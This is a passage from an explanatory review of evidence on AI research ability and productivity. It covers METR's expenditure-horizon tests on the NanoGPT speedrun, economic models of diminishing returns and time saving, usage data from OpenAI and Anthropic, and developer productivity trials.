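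The true cost could be much higher. The estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contributors used. It also leaves out about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion that one contributor, who held 18 records, reported over a year. That comes to 28 hours a record, more than the average of 24 hours that the pair reported for the six records, so including those hours would roughly double the cost.

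METR then tested six AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to \$10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between \$600 and \$3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 per cent faster, respectively. At METR's estimated rate, \$10,000 of human work would have made it 4 per cent faster.

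Even some of these gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads the training data, but rejected brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

The horizons in dollars depend heavily on the human curve:

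| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost the two models' ranking reverses. The \$14,400 figure exceeds the \$10,000 that METR allowed, so it requires extrapolating the AI's curve past the end of the run. The speed-ups themselves don't depend on any estimate of human effort.

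METR expects a more efficient setup to cut costs, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of spending in most runs. It doubts this would change the horizons much, because the curves were already fairly flat. The starting record included some AI contributions, which left fewer easy gains and probably shortened the horizons.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the experiment left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested these models on a different version of the contest, which concentrates on the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the network during training. Its results give the share of the gap between the starting point and the human record that each model closed:

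| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 grew from 5 points after a day to 28 by the end, partly because Fable 5 ran three times as long. These runs don't give an expenditure horizon because there is no cost figure for the human record, but they suggest that METR's figures were soon out of date.

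An expenditure horizon compares people working alone with AI working alone, but most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of their own time to speed up a training script, with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It also fixed people's hours, not total spending.

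### Easy gains and then a stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why an AI might lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI picks faster for the money but reaches only the lowest share, $\lambda$. If people and AI have spent $x_H$ and $x_A$, and find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, the share of apples left is

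$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

It is best to begin with the AI and hand over to people once the AI has spent

$$\bar x_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

Suppose the AI can reach half the apples, with $r_A=0.5$ and $r_H=0.1$ per \$1,000. The AI should stop at about \$2,800, after picking three quarters of the apples within its reach. Its expenditure horizon is about \$6,600, the budget at which the AI and a person would each leave 52 per cent of the apples. Spending another \$6,600 on the person would reduce that to 27 per cent, while spending it on the AI would reduce it only to 50 per cent, so an AI that matches a person at one budget can do worse than the person at twice that budget.

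In this model, each new generation of AI reaches higher up the tree, picks a new batch of apples and then stalls. When people then resume work, they make the same percentage progress per dollar as before. AI therefore produces a series of one-time jumps but no lasting acceleration, unless the improvements each generation finds help the next one reach far enough beyond it.

Cunningham and Shetty cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11 per cent. They also quote Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, with some six hundred still open. Both examples fit the model, but neither shows that the AI had stopped making progress.

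A "low" apple is by definition one the AI can reach, so the model can explain any single success or failure afterwards. Repeated runs are a better test. If the same AI started again from its own best result and gained as much as it had the first time, the model would be wrong. It would also be wrong if an AI limited to low apples kept pace with people at ever larger budgets, or if one new AI sped up progress permanently. That last test is hard to apply to the whole field, because companies release new AI systems so often that a series of jumps would look smooth.

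Returns clearly diminish, but the evidence is mixed on whether the best AIs have reached a ceiling. METR describes the NanoGPT curves as roughly L-shaped, as the model predicts. But it found that the newer AIs gained about the same amount from each doubling of spending, up to thousands of dollars, whereas in the model those gains must eventually shrink to nothing. In the optimiser contest, Fable 5 made as much progress after its first day as during it, although the later progress took more than a week.

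### The dispute over cost per task

Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that time horizons might be getting longer because spending is rising. METR gives each model a budget large enough for its results to level off, so a record horizon shows what is possible, whether or not it is affordable. Ord took a METR chart of horizons at different budgets and divided each budget by the length of the horizon. GPT-5 cost about \$13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and \$120 per hour on two-hour tasks, where it matched the cost of a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost \$350 per hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Ord cautioned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be too high.

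A reply used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50 per cent horizon, they typically cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. GPT-5's median success on tasks of one to two hours cost \$1.29. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. The reply also found that Ord's method overstated typical costs by a factor of 9 to 64, because it divided the budget by the model's horizon. A model must succeed at some tasks well beyond its horizon to be assigned that horizon, so the budget has to cover those longer, more expensive tasks.

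The reply is more convincing about typical costs, but extending a horizon can still be expensive. In the example with two score curves, a score of 16 costs \$256 for both the AI and the person, but the next point costs \$70 for the AI and \$33 for the person.

AISI's token counts also suggest that AI's cost advantage shrinks on long tasks. Suppose a one-hour task takes a million tokens, a 40-hour task takes a billion, and a million tokens cost \$1. An engineer at \$120 an hour would cost \$120 for the short task and \$4,800 for the long one. The AI would cost \$1 for the short task, under 1 per cent of the engineer's cost, and \$1,000 for the long one, or 21 per cent.

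The 3 per cent figure also leaves out failed attempts. METR's review includes a measure that counts them, the *cost of pass*, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If failures cost as much as successes, the 3 per cent becomes 6 per cent at a 50 per cent success rate. Checking the AI's work and redoing the failures can add far more, as they did in GDPval.

Running many agents can still be very expensive. Top researchers at OpenAI use up to \$23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

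### When AI is better at every budget

An expenditure horizon is finite only if the curves cross. If a later AI scored $4x^{1/2}$ while people still scored $x^{1/2}$, it would be ahead at every budget, so its expenditure horizon would be infinite. Using it would save $15x$, which has no maximum, and it would pass every binary test with equal budgets.

METR identifies relative cost at a fixed score as the human-based measure that would remain useful. In this case, a person would always need 16 times the AI's budget to reach the same score. A continuous time horizon would also stay finite for any given AI budget. For example, with \$16, the AI would do \$256 worth of human work. Both measures fail once an AI reaches scores that no person could reach at any price, because there is no human cost to compare. Evaluators could still rank AIs by their scores at a fixed budget or their costs at a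 fixed score.

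## Evidence from AI in use

The experiments so far tested AI on tasks that researchers had picked. Records of use cover tasks that people bring to AI, with their own files and vague instructions. These tasks are more realistic, but people mostly bring the ones they expect AI to help with, so a high success rate may reflect users' choice of tasks as much as the AI's ability.

### Who uses AI, and for what

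Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model predicts that people consult chatbots about questions that are new to them but that someone has already answered in public. Novices should therefore use chatbots more than experts, and a doctor should be more likely to use one for a legal question than for a medical one. People should also use chatbots more for well-documented subjects than for obscure ones. Most queries do seem to be requests for information, but Cunningham knew this when he wrote the model, so it doesn't test the predictions.

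The prediction about novices has the least support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. These findings don't refute the prediction, because the study measured how much people get from a session, not how often they start one. They do suggest that once AI does work in addition to answering questions, knowing what to ask for becomes valuable, much as the models of prediction and judgment imply.

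The same study found that people in every major occupation could get coding tasks done, so people do use AI successfully outside their own field. It is harder to establish whether they use it more there, because the records don't include the questions people answered without AI. If a doctor faces 100 medical questions and 10 legal ones, and asks a chatbot about 10 of the medical ones and 6 of the legal ones, the chatbot's records will show more medical use. Yet the doctor consulted it on a larger share of the legal questions (60 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the medical ones), as the model predicts.

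Programming is among the best-documented subjects, so its popularity as a use of AI fits the third prediction, but it also has other advantages, such as results that a computer can check. A better test is Cunningham's forecast that engineers who work on proprietary systems would make little use of chatbots, because the answers aren't in the training data. That forecast now looks wrong for agents inside OpenAI. In September 2026 the company reported that its coding agents excelled at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that helped researchers in person had fewer visitors, and one had stopped holding sessions. An agent can presumably read the code and error messages while it works, so it depends less on what other people have published.

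Usage records also give some support to the time horizon. For its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations from the previous November, including whether Claude had succeeded. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. It also used the success rates to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could perform, weighting tasks by their importance to the job. The estimates were high for data-entry keyers and database architects. These estimates are task shares based on real use, but Claude judged its own work, and the method provides little evidence about tasks that nobody brings to Claude.

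Comparisons over time are difficult too. By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) thought that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, and it changed how it sampled and classified them. A difference between two editions could therefore come from a change in the AI, its users or the method.

### Records from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies are a useful test case because their researchers have the newest systems and use them heavily, so slow adoption affects the results less. Their records also include estimates of both main reduced-form measures, which are how long the tasks would take a person and how much of the work AI does.

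In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often agents completed researchers' requests without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's general approach, described in the September edition, was to have an AI classifier estimate from each session how long the task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate for tasks of that length.

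METR's formula converts these four percentages into rough time horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two bands, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is close to the growth rate in METR's tests, although the horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May. In the October figures, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.5, compared with 1.87 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks and only 0.27 in the MIT study. Longer tasks therefore seem to be much harder for AI in real research work, which supports the suspicion that the MIT study's 700-word answers hid much of the difficulty.

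Two bands are weak evidence for a curve, and the classifier may have distorted it. If the classifier overestimated the length of tasks because agents struggled with them, success would appear to fall too steeply with length. The rise since March is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The effect could be large, because the estimated success rate between August and October was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team used agents only for the second kind of work, then moved two fifths of its requests to the first, its success rate would rise from 25 to about 47 per cent with no improvement in the AI.

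In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is for August, when Claude worked under human supervision, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The equivalent figure for February was under 1 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that the public could use to follow AI development, alongside the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

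The figures of 26 per cent at Anthropic and 46 per cent at OpenAI don't show which company's AI is better, because leading a piece of work is a different standard from completing it unaided. OpenAI's figure is also a success rate on requests that researchers chose to give the AI, while Anthropic's covers all research work, including what people did themselves. An AI could succeed at 46 per cent of the requests it gets and still do a tiny share of the work if people rarely used it.

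OpenAI also counts how long agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. That shows how much people rely on agents, but not how much the agents accomplish, because the total includes time spent on slow and failed runs.

### Is research going faster?

If AI is good at research, AI companies should be making faster progress. METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out whether this was happening there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

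The main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

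METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI, compared with 1.9 times with it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

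The 26 per cent share can't by itself explain a near-doubling. If the share is measured in the hours people would have needed, and the work Claude leads takes no human time, people do the other 74 per cent and the company gets through $1/0.74$, or 1.35 times, as much work. The figures are compatible if AI also speeds up the work that people lead, which the 26 per cent share doesn't include.

METR's estimate covers only progress on well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Scores could therefore be rising twice as fast even if useful ability is not.

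### From time saved to output

Even a correct task share and a correct speed-up don't determine how much more people produce. In Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, people divide their time between tasks that AI speeds up and tasks that it doesn't. Let $s$ be the share of time they spent on the first kind before they had AI, $m$ the factor by which AI speeds those tasks up, and $\varepsilon$ the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds. If people divide their time as well as they can, output rises by the factor

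$$\frac{y'}{y}=\left[(1-s)+s\,m^{\varepsilon-1}\right]^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ this becomes $m^s$. At $\varepsilon=0$ people need the two kinds of task in fixed proportions, so they use the time they save to do more of both. When $\varepsilon$ is high, they shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

Cunningham gives an example from his own work. Suppose he spends 5 minutes of an eight-hour day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take him 8 hours by hand. He seems to be doing 16 hours of work a day. But the gain depends on how long he spent on reviews before he had ChatGPT, and the formula gives very different answers:

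| Time on reviews before AI | Implied $\varepsilon$ | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours a day | 0 | 99% |
| 5 minutes a day | 1 | 5% |
| 3 seconds a day (about 13 minutes a year) | 2 | 1% |

In every row, AI makes reviews 96 times as fast, and they now take up 1 per cent of the day. If someone used to spend half the day on reviews, ChatGPT has nearly doubled their output. If they hardly ever did reviews, the reviews probably weren't worth much to them, and doing them faster adds little value. Cunningham suspects that most of his own use is closer to the second case.

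METR (2026) expresses the same point as two limits. The gain in the value of someone's work is at least the speed-up on their old mix of tasks and at most the speed-up on their new mix. If Cunningham spent 5 minutes a day on reviews both before and after, the limits are 1 and 99 per cent and the true gain is 5 per cent. The upper limit, which records of AI use most naturally provide, can therefore be almost useless.

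METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. Epoch AI made similar estimates for software engineers and calls them an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

Researchers can ask workers about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Even these lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in two or more answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Enthusiasts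 may also be overrepresented, because few of the people METR emailed replied.

In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this would imply that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is within the range that METR's respondents gave. Both figures are based on opinions, and neither group had to make the trade.

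Counting output instead of time has the same problem. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. For example, if coding took a third of researchers' time both before and after the increase, their effective output would have grown by a factor of $8^{1/3}=2$. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and the gain in effective output falls to a factor of about 1.6.

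### METR's developer trial

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

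The result surprised many people, but it fits what METR later learned about time horizons. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimates the newer model's horizon at about an hour, measured by how long tasks take someone new to the code. If these developers were faster than newcomers by the same factor that METR found between maintainers and contractors, they would need only 3 to 12 minutes for such tasks. Their median task took over an hour, so the AI of early 2025 could be expected to give them little help.

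METR repeated the trial later in 2025 with newer tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates an average speed-up of 6 per cent, 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) attributes the resulting selection mainly to higher expectations of AI, and partly to a cut in pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and does not affect the rest, saving 20 per cent overall. If developers keep 30 of those 40 out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving falls to 7 per cent. Some developers also told METR that they now chose different kinds of task to suit AI, so even an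 accurate measure of time saved might not match the gain in value.

The original trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is badly out of date as evidence about current AI. A similar trial would be expensive because developers now expect to lose much more by working without AI.

### Adoption and productivity statistics

National statistics cover nearly all paid work, so they avoid the problem of choosing tasks. They can rule out some claims about AI's effects. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent in a year, for example, AI can't have raised it by 10 per cent unless something else lowered it by about 7 per cent.

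Productivity figures are much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose economists knew that AI had added half a percentage point to productivity, and that it cut costs by 20 per cent on every task it performed. They still could not tell whether AI performed half of all tasks in firms that account for 5 per cent of output, or a tenth of the tasks in firms that account for 25 per cent. Both would raise productivity by the same amount, even though the task share is five times as high in the first case.

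Adoption figures help to separate those two cases, but a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to write an occasional email or to run its accounts. If AI improved and the same firms used it for twice as many tasks, the adoption rate would not change. Wide adoption suggests that firms find AI useful for something. Low adoption is harder to interpret, since a firm may be waiting for better AI or for staff who know how to use the AI it could already buy.

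Productivity statistics can even fall when AI makes people better off. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a simple will gets much the same thing as a client who pays a lawyer \$500, but the fee disappears from GDP, at least until the lawyer finds other work and the customer spends the money elsewhere. Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model predicts that chatbots could lower measured GDP in this way.
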